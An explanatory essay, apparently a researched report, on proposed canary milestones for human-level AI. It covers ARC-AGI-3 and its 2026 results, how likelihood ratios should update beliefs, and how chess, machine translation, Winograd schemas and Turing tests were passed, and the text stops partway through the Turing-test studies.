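# Canary milestones for AGI, and what happened when they were passed

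## What is a canary milestone, and what can passing one show?

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds reasoning tests for AI systems, released a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. The foundation said, in Semafor's paraphrase, that it would warn when true artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. The leading AI systems scored below 1% at the time. In September OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

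The foundation called the result a major milestone but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", quoted in TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Someone who had read only the spring coverage might reasonably wonder what the warning was for. The answer depends on what people claim when they propose a test as a sign of AGI, which they often leave vague.

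People have proposed signs of this kind for about seventy years: chess, machine translation, a conversation in which a judge cannot tell the machine from a person. A *milestone* is a named achievement by an AI system that someone proposed in advance as meaningful. A *canary* is a milestone that its proposer expects AI to pass before human-level AI exists, so that the pass gives warning, as canaries once warned coal miners of bad air. (A "canary string" is a different thing, a marker that test makers put in their files to help developers keep the test data out of training sets.)

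### What the milestones lead to

AGI means AI with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. There is no agreed test for it, and people who use the term disagree about what that breadth includes. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical paper behind the games, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, how a system copes with something new matters far more than the skills it already has. The paper argues that current models are not AGI because their reasoning works well in fields where they already have plenty of knowledge and an exact way to check answers, while human reasoning does not depend on prior knowledge of the field in this way.

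People who use other definitions reach other conclusions. Semafor noted in its item on the launch that the physicist who coined the term "AGI" and the chief executive of Nvidia had both recently said that AGI was already here. They and the ARC Prize Foundation were considering the same generation of models, so they presumably disagreed at least partly about what "AGI" means.

Researchers who survey experts about the future of AI often ask about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) instead of AGI. Its definition changes from study to study, though the term sounds more exact. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) defines HLMI as an AI system, or a collection of them, that performs at the level of an average human adult on the key cognitive measures required for economically relevant tasks. The paper also cites an expert survey by Grace and colleagues, which sets the bar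 at the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That bar is much higher, because a machine could match an average adult at reasoning, memory and language years before it could do plumbing more cheaply than a human. A milestone passed between those two points would give early warning of HLMI as the survey defines it, but would come too late for the definition in *Artificial Canaries*.

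### Tests and how they end

Many recent milestones are scores on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to work out the goal of each game without instructions, and the score depends on how many moves the player needs. To score a level, the foundation divides the human baseline by the AI's number of moves and squares the result. An AI that solves a level in twice as many moves as the baseline therefore earns 25% for it. A low score on such a test can mean that a system failed, or that it succeeded but used many more moves than the baseline.

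A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the two earlier ARC-AGI tests as effectively saturated. The same benchmark can be saturated with one *harness* but not with another. The harness is the software around a model during a test, which supplies prompts, memory and tools. Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting of reasoning effort, including none, with a harness that kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. With a plainer harness that kept only the notes Astra wrote, its scores still differed greatly between settings.

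*Resolution* is the decision, under stated rules, on whether a predicted milestone has been reached. Under the unusually careful rule in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, an AI beats the benchmark when it matches or exceeds human efficiency on games it sees for the first time, averaged across all the private games. Even so, a referee in September would have had to decide which harness counts and whether the published scores were enough. Those scores covered the 55 private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models, but not another 55 that it guards more closely for its prize competition. With a looser milestone, such as "AI understands language", two honest referees could look at the same system and never agree on whether it had passed.

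### Three claims about a pass

Even if everyone agrees that a system has passed a test, what they can conclude depends on whether the proposer offered the test as sufficient for human-level AI, as necessary for it, or as a sign that it is coming.

A milestone is an *arrival test* if passing it is sufficient for AGI. For example, someone might hold that a machine is an AGI if it can learn any job a person can learn, as fast as a person. If a machine passes that test, they have to accept that AGI exists. A failure is weaker evidence, since a machine of human-level ability might fail for some incidental reason, such as giving itself away in conversation by doing arithmetic too fast. The drawback of an arrival test is its timing. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher sceptical of the more alarming predictions, made this objection to waiting for the full Turing test, the conversation test mentioned above.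 According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he thought a pass would come too late to be useful and listed earlier canaries to watch for instead.

If a milestone is a necessary condition for AGI, failing it shows that a machine is not an AGI, while passing it only removes one objection. An example is "No machine is an AGI if it cannot work out a simple game that untrained people work out in minutes." Much of what people connected with ARC-AGI-3 said before September has this form. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* quotes Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the project, as saying that saturation would not mean AGI, but that one can be "very confident" that AGI does not exist while the benchmark remains unsolved. The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs* reports that, during the benchmark's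 preview, the project team wrote of the gap between human and machine learning, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." People who held this view before the pass could decline to call Astra an AGI after it without contradicting themselves.

Whether the condition is necessary depends on how high the bar is set. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that "Humans score 100%", but that figure describes the testers as a group. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion if at least two of them finished it. More than two testers finished many of the games, but requiring a score of 100% for human-level performance would still exclude many people. This problem does not affect the more modest claim that a system scoring near zero on such games lacks something ordinary people have.

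The canary claim is weaker than either and probably the most useful: "Once an AI learns unfamiliar games quickly, one that learns most jobs will probably follow within a few years." A pass makes it more likely, but not certain, that human-level AI will arrive soon. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, seems to have meant something like this. Semafor cites his remark to *Fast Company* that if scores climbed quickly, AI would have taken a genuine step towards AGI. Semafor also describes a test that will "warn when" AGI arrives, which confuses a canary with an arrival test, because a warning has to come before the event.

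Cremer and Whittlestone give the fullest explanation of why one achievement might be a sign of others to come. They assume that capabilities build on each other, and that some make many others possible. Their method is to ask experts what current systems cannot do, and to treat overcoming each limitation as a milestone. A group of experts then draws a graph, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows, or those that AI must pass to reach something important. In a trial run, Cremer and Whittlestone took the limitations from interviews with 25 experts and drew the arrows themselves. One of the three candidate canaries was flexible memory, the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge, which they supposed would allow continual learning and the revision of old beliefs.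 They call the graph far from definitive. The choice of canaries depends on the arrows being right, and nobody can check an arrow until AI has passed the milestones at both ends of it.

They also concede that progress after a pass could be very rapid, leaving little time to act on even a correct warning. A proposer who wants people to act on the warning should therefore say roughly how long before human-level AI they expect the canary to be passed.

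### How much a pass should change a belief

"More likely" can mean slightly or enormously more likely. The *likelihood ratio* makes the difference explicit. It is the probability of a result if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the hypothesis is false. To update a belief, express it as odds and multiply:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

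Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the hypothesis that AI will reach general ability within five years. (Without a date, no later event could prove the person wrong.) A 20% chance is odds of 1:4. Suppose also that AI would pass a certain test with probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so a pass multiplies the odds by 4, from 1:4 to 1:1, and raises the probability from 20% to 50%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real test.

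A failure should also change the estimate. Its probability is 0.2 if general ability is near and 0.8 if it is not, so the ratio is one quarter, the odds fall to 1 to 16, and the belief drops to about 6%. Anyone who would raise their estimate after a pass must also be willing to lower it after a failure. The average of the two possible new beliefs, weighted by how likely each result was beforehand (32% for the pass, 68% for the failure), is exactly the original 20%.

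The three kinds of claim differ in which probabilities they fix. The table uses a starting belief of 20% throughout. Its figures are again invented, except for the 0 that defines an arrival test and the 1 that defines a necessary condition.

| Claim | Hypothesis | Chance of a pass if true | Chance of a pass if false | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival test | Human-level AI is here | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 11% |
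| Necessary condition | Human-level AI is here | 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Canary | General ability is near | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% | 6% |

Real tests rarely score a 0 or a 1. Anyone who proposes an arrival test implies that no narrow system could ever pass it, which is a very strong claim about machines that nobody has built yet.

The *diagnostic value* of a result is how much it should change belief in a hypothesis. A result with a likelihood ratio of 1 has no diagnostic value, however impressive the performance looks. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation published a program that scores 100% on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying moves that humans had made. That score is equally probable whether AGI is near or decades away, so it should not change anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive.

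Arguments about milestones tend to focus on the chance of a pass if general ability is near. That chance is usually high, since a truly general system would manage the test easily. The chance of a pass if general ability is not near is harder to estimate, because it requires imagining all the ways a limited system might pass, and it can rise once developers aim at the test. Several design choices in ARC-AGI-3 make sense as attempts to keep this second chance low. The foundation accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries, made the private games unlike the public ones, and said it would discount scores from systems specially prepared for the benchmark.

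Some people choose canaries without aiming for a high ratio. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest a low threshold for what counts as one, because they argue that wasting some effort on false alarms is better than missing a large change. That may well be sensible for a government deciding what to monitor. But AI will then pass more of the canaries on the list when no large change is coming, so a pass on any one of them should change beliefs less.

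## How were chess, translation and common-sense tests passed before human-level AI?

Researchers have sometimes claimed that a particular task draws on everything a mind can do, so only a machine with general, human-level intelligence could do it. They call such a task *AI-complete*. If the claim is right, success at the task would show that human-level AI had arrived, with no risk of a false alarm.

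Fanya Montalvo, an AI researcher, coined the term "AI-complete" by analogy with *NP-complete*. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly convert every other problem in NP into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of NP. Erik Mueller applied the idea to AI in his 1987 doctoral thesis, where he wrote that solving one AI problem would let us solve all the others. By 1991 the term was in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang.

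The analogy lacks a proof. Someone who calls a problem NP-complete has to show how other problems can be converted into it. Nobody has shown how to convert every task a mind can do into translation, and most tasks labelled AI-complete have no formal statement that would make such a proof possible. In practice, the label reflects a judgement that general intelligence is sufficient for the task, which hardly anyone doubts, and also necessary. People thought general intelligence was necessary for chess and translation long before the label existed, and in 2010 they thought the same about a test of common sense, but machines later did well at all three.

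### Chess

In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote that chess was the intellectual game par excellence and that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, quotes the line from a later paper by Simon and places it in a long tradition of treating skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence.

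Claude Shannon, who wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, had been more careful in 1950. He thought that a program that played well would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their concept of thinking. The second option resembles the later complaint that people stop calling a problem AI once a machine has solved it.

Douglas Hofstadter made the strongest claim in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where he speculated that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. The programs that could "will be programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and one of them might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. Ernest Davis recalls in his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after a computer had beaten the world champion, that this prediction seemed far-fetched to him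 even in 1979, though he allows that hindsight might be deceiving him.

In 1989, Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, accepted the same link between chess and other abilities but drew the opposite conclusion. He said that a computer that could beat the champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history and people. He thought this was impossible, so he concluded that a computer could not beat the champion.

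IBM's computer Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using a basic design that was more than forty years old. *Learning to Play*, Plaat's textbook on game-playing programs, traces the design to a paper by Alan Turing from the early 1950s. A search function plays out possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores how good each resulting position is for the machine.

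In principle, a program could play chess without an evaluation function, because chess is finite and the program could follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backwards to the best move. But according to Ensmenger, a typical master game lasts 84 turns, counting both players, with about 38 legal moves at each. The number of possible lines therefore has more than 130 digits, which is too many to search. A real program has to stop after some number of turns and use the evaluation function to estimate how good the position is.

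Suppose the machine is choosing between moves A and B and looks one reply ahead. After A, the opponent has two replies, leading to positions that the evaluation function scores at +3 and −5. After B, the scores are +1 and 0. A competent opponent will choose whatever is worst for the machine, so A is worth −5, B is worth 0, and the machine plays B. This rule is called *minimax*, and it works the same way in a tree many turns deep. Alpha–beta pruning saves time without changing which move the machine picks. If the machine has already scored B at 0, it can abandon A as soon as it finds the reply worth −5, whatever the other reply is worth.

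Deep Blue evaluated millions of possible plays every second, according to the history-of-science magazine Distillations. This procedure gave it no capacity to become bored with chess.

Newell, Shaw, Simon and Hofstadter had generalized from how people play chess to how any strong player must play. A person can examine very few positions before moving, and so must rely on judgement, memory and a feel for the opponent, all of which are useful outside chess. A machine that examines millions of positions needs these abilities far less. Shannon had recommended chess as a research problem because the permitted moves and the goal are sharply defined. Those features also let a program win without knowing anything beyond the board.

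John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, complained that chess programs were "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". Researchers called chess the fruit fly of AI. Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes McCarthy's reply that the field had behaved like geneticists who organised fruit-fly races and bred flies to win them. Hofstadter also came to think that Deep Blue's victory revealed nothing about how people play. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he asked, in a passage that Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* reproduces.

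Ensmenger goes further and argues that the success of minimax drew researchers away from more productive questions and yielded little theory. That may be too harsh on games research as a whole. Plaat describes how researchers turned next to Go, where minimax worked badly, and had to find new methods, including random sampling of possible games and neural networks that learned to judge positions. A program that combined the two beat a leading Go professional in 2016. The chess victory was weak evidence about general intelligence, but work on games eventually produced methods with wider uses.

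### Translation

Chess requires no knowledge of the outside world, so perhaps it was a poor choice of milestone. Translation seems much better in this respect, because the texts can be about anything.

The most famous argument that machines could not translate well on their own came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University and one of the first people to work on the problem. He believed that in 1952 he had been the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, he estimated, the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers, many of whom thought a working system was just around the corner. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he argued that their goal of fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable. By high quality he meant the standard of an average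 qualified translator, who also makes mistakes.

Bar-Hillel's proof is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. It rests on the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story in which little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen. Any reader picks the playpen at once, because a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out, since dictionaries don't give the sizes of boxes and pens.

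Bar-Hillel considered two replies. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped to start the field, had suggested that a machine could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for intelligent readers, because a machine could read the whole paragraph, or the whole book, and still not know how big a playpen is.

His colleagues usually replied that the machine could be given the missing knowledge. He wrote that this would require a universal encyclopedia, an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". The number of facts that people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when needed instead of storing them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine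 draw such inferences when a person would.

Bar-Hillel said he didn't know how often such sentences occur, and thought they might be rare in scientific texts. But he argued that a translation service claiming human quality would need a human editor if any occurred at all. He also warned against the "80% fallacy", the belief that someone who has solved most of a problem is nearly finished, when the last fifth could take many times the effort of the rest.

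Some of the people best placed to judge the argument accepted it. Oettinger (1963), who worked on machine translation at Harvard, wrote that he agreed with its main outlines. Bar-Hillel (1962) himself had already concluded that fully automatic translation would never be nearly as good as the work of qualified translators, even for scientific material.

The methods that eventually worked did not start from an encyclopedia. Around 1990 a group at IBM built translation systems from counts of words in large collections of text. To translate an English sentence *e* into French, such a system looks for the French sentence *f* that maximises

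P(*f*) × P(*e* | *f*)

The system estimates P(*f*), the probability of *f* as a piece of French, from French text. It estimates P(*e* | *f*), the probability of the English sentence as a translation of *f*, from texts that exist in both languages, such as the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. For Bar-Hillel's sentence, the system would compare a box "dans le stylo" with a box "dans le parc". The early systems counted only short runs of words, and "dans le parc" is very common in French, mostly because *parc*, the word for playpen, also means "park". Such a system might well have chosen the playpen correctly because the phrase is common, without using any information about the size of toy boxes.

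Neural translation, which displaced these systems in the 2010s, uses far more of the context. A network represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts the list according to the other words in the passage. If toys, children and playpens often appeared together in its training text, the words "toy" and "little John" can push "pen" towards the right meaning. Weaver's proposal therefore did better than Bar-Hillel expected. Bar-Hillel was right that context is no use without some knowledge of the world. But he assumed that someone would have to write the knowledge down and program the inferences, whereas a network can pick up a serviceable part of both from text. (The training text of today's language models does include encyclopedias.)

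He came close to seeing the exception elsewhere in the 1960 survey, where he wrote that he did not believe machines would ever consistently produce high-quality translations unless their programs enabled them to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word". Read alongside the appendix, that remark seems more like a correct guess about the method than a proof of impossibility.

In March 2018 researchers at Microsoft announced that their system had reached parity with human translators on Chinese-to-English news. Bilingual judges had scored translations one sentence at a time, and their average score for the machine's was not statistically significantly lower than for the professionals'. Two groups soon challenged the claim. One of them, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk, asked professional translators to compare the same kinds of output and found that they preferred the human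 versions more strongly when they read whole documents than when they read isolated sentences. A machine that translates each sentence separately can translate the same name or term inconsistently, which judges can't notice if they see only one sentence at a time.

Antonio Toral and colleagues found that about half of the Chinese "originals" in the test set had been translated from English. Translated prose tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. Human translators were still ahead on the sentences originally written in Chinese. The Microsoft result was real, but it covered only isolated sentences from a partly unsuitable test set.

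General-purpose language models have since taken over from systems built only to translate. In 2024 the chatbot model Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in most of the eleven language pairs compared by the Conference on Machine Translation, an annual research meeting that uses professional human judges. The organisers nevertheless subtitled their report "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet" (LLM stands for large language model, MT for machine translation). In 2025 they chose harder texts because the older ones no longer tested the best systems, and they subtitled that year's report "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

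In late 2026 Bar-Hillel's milestone is still unresolved, partly because he never said which languages and texts would count, or how many errors an average translator makes. His example is no longer much of an obstacle, but his worry about fluent errors has held up better. He warned in 1960 that a smooth translation with a few wrong sentences could be more dangerous than a clumsy one, because readers would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

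### Winograd schemas

"The box was in the pen" tests common sense as much as translation. In 2010 Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, turned similar sentences into a formal test, which he meant to replace the Turing test. He named it the Winograd Schema Challenge after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) is the main source for this account of the test's success and failure. Ernest Davis, one of the paper's five authors, wrote most of the schemas, and he had also found Hofstadter's chess prediction far-fetched.

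The best-known schema begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too" and ends in either "large" or "small". The machine has to identify what "it" refers to, which is the trophy if the last word is "large" and the suitcase if it is "small". As with the toy box, a reader seems to need to know that things go into containers bigger than themselves.

Levesque paired the sentences to prevent shortcuts. The two sentences in each pair are identical except for a word or two, and the examiner picks one of them at random. A program that always chooses the most recently mentioned noun will be right on one sentence of every pair and wrong on the other, so it will average 50%, the same as guessing. The same is true of a program that uses any other clue that does not depend on the changed word.

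Levesque also had rules against Winograd schemas whose wording gave away the answer. He excluded a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. He also excluded one about a racecar that passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. A good schema was supposed to be "Google-proof", meaning that counting words on the web would not reveal the answer. People score about 92% on the schemas in most studies. Levesque and his colleagues concluded that a program would need common-sense knowledge and the ability to reason with it to score close to that.

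Several researchers doubted this from the start. Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess, wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would lead clever engineers to find tricks for one narrow kind of sentence "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told one of the organisers that a smart graduate student could probably solve it with the right resources. Vid Kocijan, the paper's first author, was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

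For a few years the doubts seemed premature. The only formal contest, held in 2016, tested six systems on 60 pronoun problems from published texts, as a qualifying round for the Winograd schemas themselves. The best entry scored 58%. If each question had two options, random guessing would score that high about one time in eight, and the best of six random guessers would do so more than half the time. Most entrants had built in the knowledge needed for the published examples, which did not help with new ones.

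Language models changed this within three years. Early systems replaced "it" with "the trophy", then with "the suitcase", and chose whichever sentence the model gave a higher probability. Later systems added *fine-tuning*, which is further training on similar pronoun problems. The table gives scores on the standard set of 273 sentences.

| Year | System | Trained on pronoun problems? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
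| 2018 | Hand-written rules with web searches | No | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Small language models | No | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | No | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT (Kocijan's system) | Yes | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | Yes | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | No | 88.3% |

RoBERTa's jump came from training on WinoGrande, a data set that Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues built as a harder test. They paid crowd workers to write about 44,000 sentences, then used an algorithm to remove the easy ones. The algorithm trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and threw out sentences that more than three quarters of them got right, on the theory that such sentences contained a give-away. This left 12,282 sentences. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the new test, against 94% for people. With WinoGrande as training material, it reached 90.1% on the old test.

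By 2021 a system called UNICORN had scored about 91% on WinoGrande too. Kocijan and colleagues found that many of WinoGrande's sentences were not Winograd schemas. Some were badly written, and others had obvious word associations, such as "anxiety" with "nerves". The filter had also often deleted only one sentence of a pair. By their count, 56% of the remaining questions had no twin and so lacked the protection that Levesque had designed.

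Paul Trichelair and colleagues went back to the original schemas to see whether the skill would survive small changes. They asked people to mark the sentences that could be solved by simple associations, and found 37 of the 273, or 13.6%. In one, a tree has fallen through a roof and the speaker must get "it" either repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove trees, so the verb gives away the answer. The researchers also swapped the two candidates where the sentence allowed it. A system that understands the sentence should then change its answer, but the neural systems did worse after the swap, while the system with hand-written rules did not.

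The associative sentences can't explain the whole rise, because a system that got all 37 right and guessed on the rest would score only about 57%. There is also some doubt about whether using word associations to answer them counts as cheating. It is common sense that people repair roofs, and Kocijan and colleagues concede that nobody had clearly distinguished this kind of knowledge from word statistics.

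Yanai Elazar and colleagues made a more damaging change in 2021, when they gave credit only if a system got both sentences of a pair right. This rule lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%, and the score for a system that ignores the word changed between the two sentences from 50% to zero. It has little effect on a strong system, since getting 90% of single sentences right means getting 80% to 90% of pairs right, depending on how the errors fall. But when Elazar's group also removed the special training on pronoun problems, popular language models of the time fell to chance. They concluded that most of the progress came from that training, and little from common sense acquired from ordinary text.

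Researchers also tried to make systems explain their answers, an idea suggested as early as 2013. In several data sets, a system had to pick or give the correct explanation for its answer. The models that Kocijan and colleagues reviewed often chose the right noun but the wrong explanation. Those models date from around 2020, so the result is weak evidence about models in 2026. Requiring explanations is also not an easy way to fix the test. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) points out that writing lists of explanations would make the schemas even harder to construct, and that free-form answers would be harder to mark.

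Kocijan and colleagues accept that the critics of 2011 were right. They say they wrongly assumed that if people do a task by one method, a machine must use it too. They add that chess was different, since nobody believed it essential to an intelligent agent. But Simon wrote as if it were, and he and Hofstadter had made the same mistake in assuming that a machine would have to play chess as people do.

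### Which explanation fits which case?

A system might pass one of these tests before human-level AI for three reasons. It may have found shortcuts in the test data, the task may never have needed generality, or the system may have become more general. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about a particular system, and no single one fits every case, though people often treat them as rival theories of AI progress.

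A system that relies on shortcuts should do much worse when someone rewords the questions or removes cues that give away the answers. Deep Blue's match against Kasparov was already a severe test of this kind, because he could play any legal move and was trying to find its weaknesses. Deep Blue could really play chess, without relying on shortcuts. It could do almost nothing else, as one would expect if chess never required generality. Later programs that taught themselves several board games were more general, but they came twenty years after the milestone, so they can't explain how it was passed.

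The fine-tuned Winograd systems of 2019 fit the shortcut explanation. Their skill depended heavily on special training and weakened under changes that would hardly trouble a person. But shortcuts may not fully explain their performance, because a system could also learn something true about pronouns from 40,000 examples and be unable to use it for anything else. Kocijan and colleagues raise this possibility, suggesting that a model might "know" that small objects fit in large containers when it resolves a pronoun, but not in any other task. If so, pronoun resolution, like chess, required less general ability than people had thought.

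The explanation for translation differs by period. The dedicated systems of the 2010s translated a great deal of ordinary text well and had no other abilities, so much of translation evidently does not need general intelligence. The 2018 claim of parity rested partly on shortcuts, because the test used isolated sentences and source texts that were themselves translations. But flaws in a test set cannot explain how a system gives readers usable translations of new articles every day. By 2024 the best translation systems were models that could also write programs and answer questions about history. Greater generality is the natural explanation for their advantage, though it is hard to separate the effect of breadth from the effects of size and more training text.

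GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the same test, close to RoBERTa's 90.1%, without special training on pronoun problems, and it could do many other language tasks. *Contamination*, the presence of test questions in the training data, may have inflated its score. OpenAI found 132 of the schemas in GPT-3's training text in some form, but the score fell by less than three points when OpenAI left out the questions its check had flagged. GPT-3's result was therefore probably better evidence of a broad ability than RoBERTa's, even though the score was lower.

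## Has the Turing test been passed?

Levesque wanted his schemas to replace the Turing test because he thought a chatbot could get through a conversation with jokes and evasions. Language models have since passed several versions of the test. In the best-known experiment, judges chatted with a person and a machine for five minutes and picked the machine as the human 73% of the time. But no machine has yet passed the far stricter version that two technologists bet on in 2002, which includes 24 hours of interviews. Whether AI has passed the Turing test depends on the rules, and Turing left most of them open.

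### Turing's game and his forecast

Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose chess program came up earlier, described the *imitation game* in a 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version most people know, the judge questions a person and a machine and says which is which.

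According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025), Turing was happy with chess as a test until 1949, when two critics, Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, dismissed it as bound by rules and demanded mastery of human language instead.

Turing offered the game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. He conceded that a machine might fail the game yet do something that deserved to be called thinking, because its thinking might be very unlike a person's. He replied that this objection would not matter if a machine did play the game well. He also thought people could settle the question about thinking without first solving the mysteries of consciousness, which he did not claim a pass would solve.

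In the same paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions, so the machine would fool at least 30% of interrogators. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of a personalised version of the game, points out that people often mistake this forecast for the pass mark. Turing also expected that by the end of the century one would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

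Turing did not think a machine at this level would have mastered the game. In a 1952 BBC discussion, the mathematician Max Newman asked him how long it would be before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred, and Turing said at least 100 years. His forecast for 2000 was wrong, and language models may well have beaten his forecast for 2052, depending on what "no questions barred" requires.

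### Chatbots before language models

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose most famous script imitates a psychotherapist. The script looks for a keyword in the user's sentence and applies that keyword's rule. Someone who types "I am unhappy" might get the reply "How long have you been unhappy?" If no rule fits, the program prints a stock phrase such as "Please go on." Some users confided in it, and researchers now use the term *ELIZA effect* for people's tendency to attribute a mind to a program that uses simple tricks.

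Weizenbaum called his experiment a striking form of Turing's test. Gonçalves thinks it replaced Turing's question, whether a machine could learn enough to converse like a person, with the question of how little machinery it takes to make people attribute intelligence to a computer. Weizenbaum had his answer within four years, whereas Turing had expected the work on his own question to take decades.

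The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that the businessman Hugh Loebner founded at the start of the 1990s, rewarded programs much like ELIZA. A program called PC Therapist won the first three contests. In 1995 Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize" and spare everyone the publicity. Andrew Ng writes in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that the contest showed a program needed to simulate human typing errors to fool the judges. The contest ended around 2020. In about thirty years, its organisers never declared that a program had passed, according to Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024).

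In 2014 the organisers of an event at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test. It had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, according to *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025). The organisers treated Turing's 30% forecast as a pass mark. But judges who couldn't tell the chatbot from a human would have been wrong about half the time, rather than a third.

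The other main objection was that the program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa writing in his second language, which gave judges an excuse for any ignorance, odd grammar or change of subject. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the public version whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, and it replied that it couldn't choose right now. That is a much easier question than Bar-Hillel's about the toy box and the playpen. Goostman's result provides very little evidence about machine intelligence, though it is decent evidence of how lenient judges are in a five-minute conversation.

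### The controlled studies

Until recently, few Turing tests were proper experiments. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a series of them. For their 2024 study, they recruited 500 people online and used a simplified, two-party format. Each judge chatted with one partner for five minutes and then said whether it was a human or an AI. The partner could be a real person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a check, because the judges' failure to spot GPT-4 would mean little if they could not spot even ELIZA.

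Judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. GPT-4 met the criterion for success that Jones and Bergen had registered before the experiment, which was that judges do no better than chance at detecting the model while still detecting ELIZA. But judges called real people human significantly more often than they did GPT-4, so they could still tell the two apart to some extent.

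The two-party format allows this sort of ambiguity because judges can lean towards one answer. A trusting judge, for example, will pass nearly everyone. Turing's format avoids this problem because the judge knows that one of the other two parties is a person and the other is a machine, and has to choose which is which. Jones and Bergen used this format in their next study, released as a preprint in March 2025 and published in peer-reviewed form as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026).

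The main experiments had 284 participants, of whom 126 were undergraduates in San Diego and 158 came from an online recruitment site. Each took part in eight rounds. The interrogator had five minutes to question both witnesses in side-by-side conversations on a split screen. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) also describes a replication with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations.

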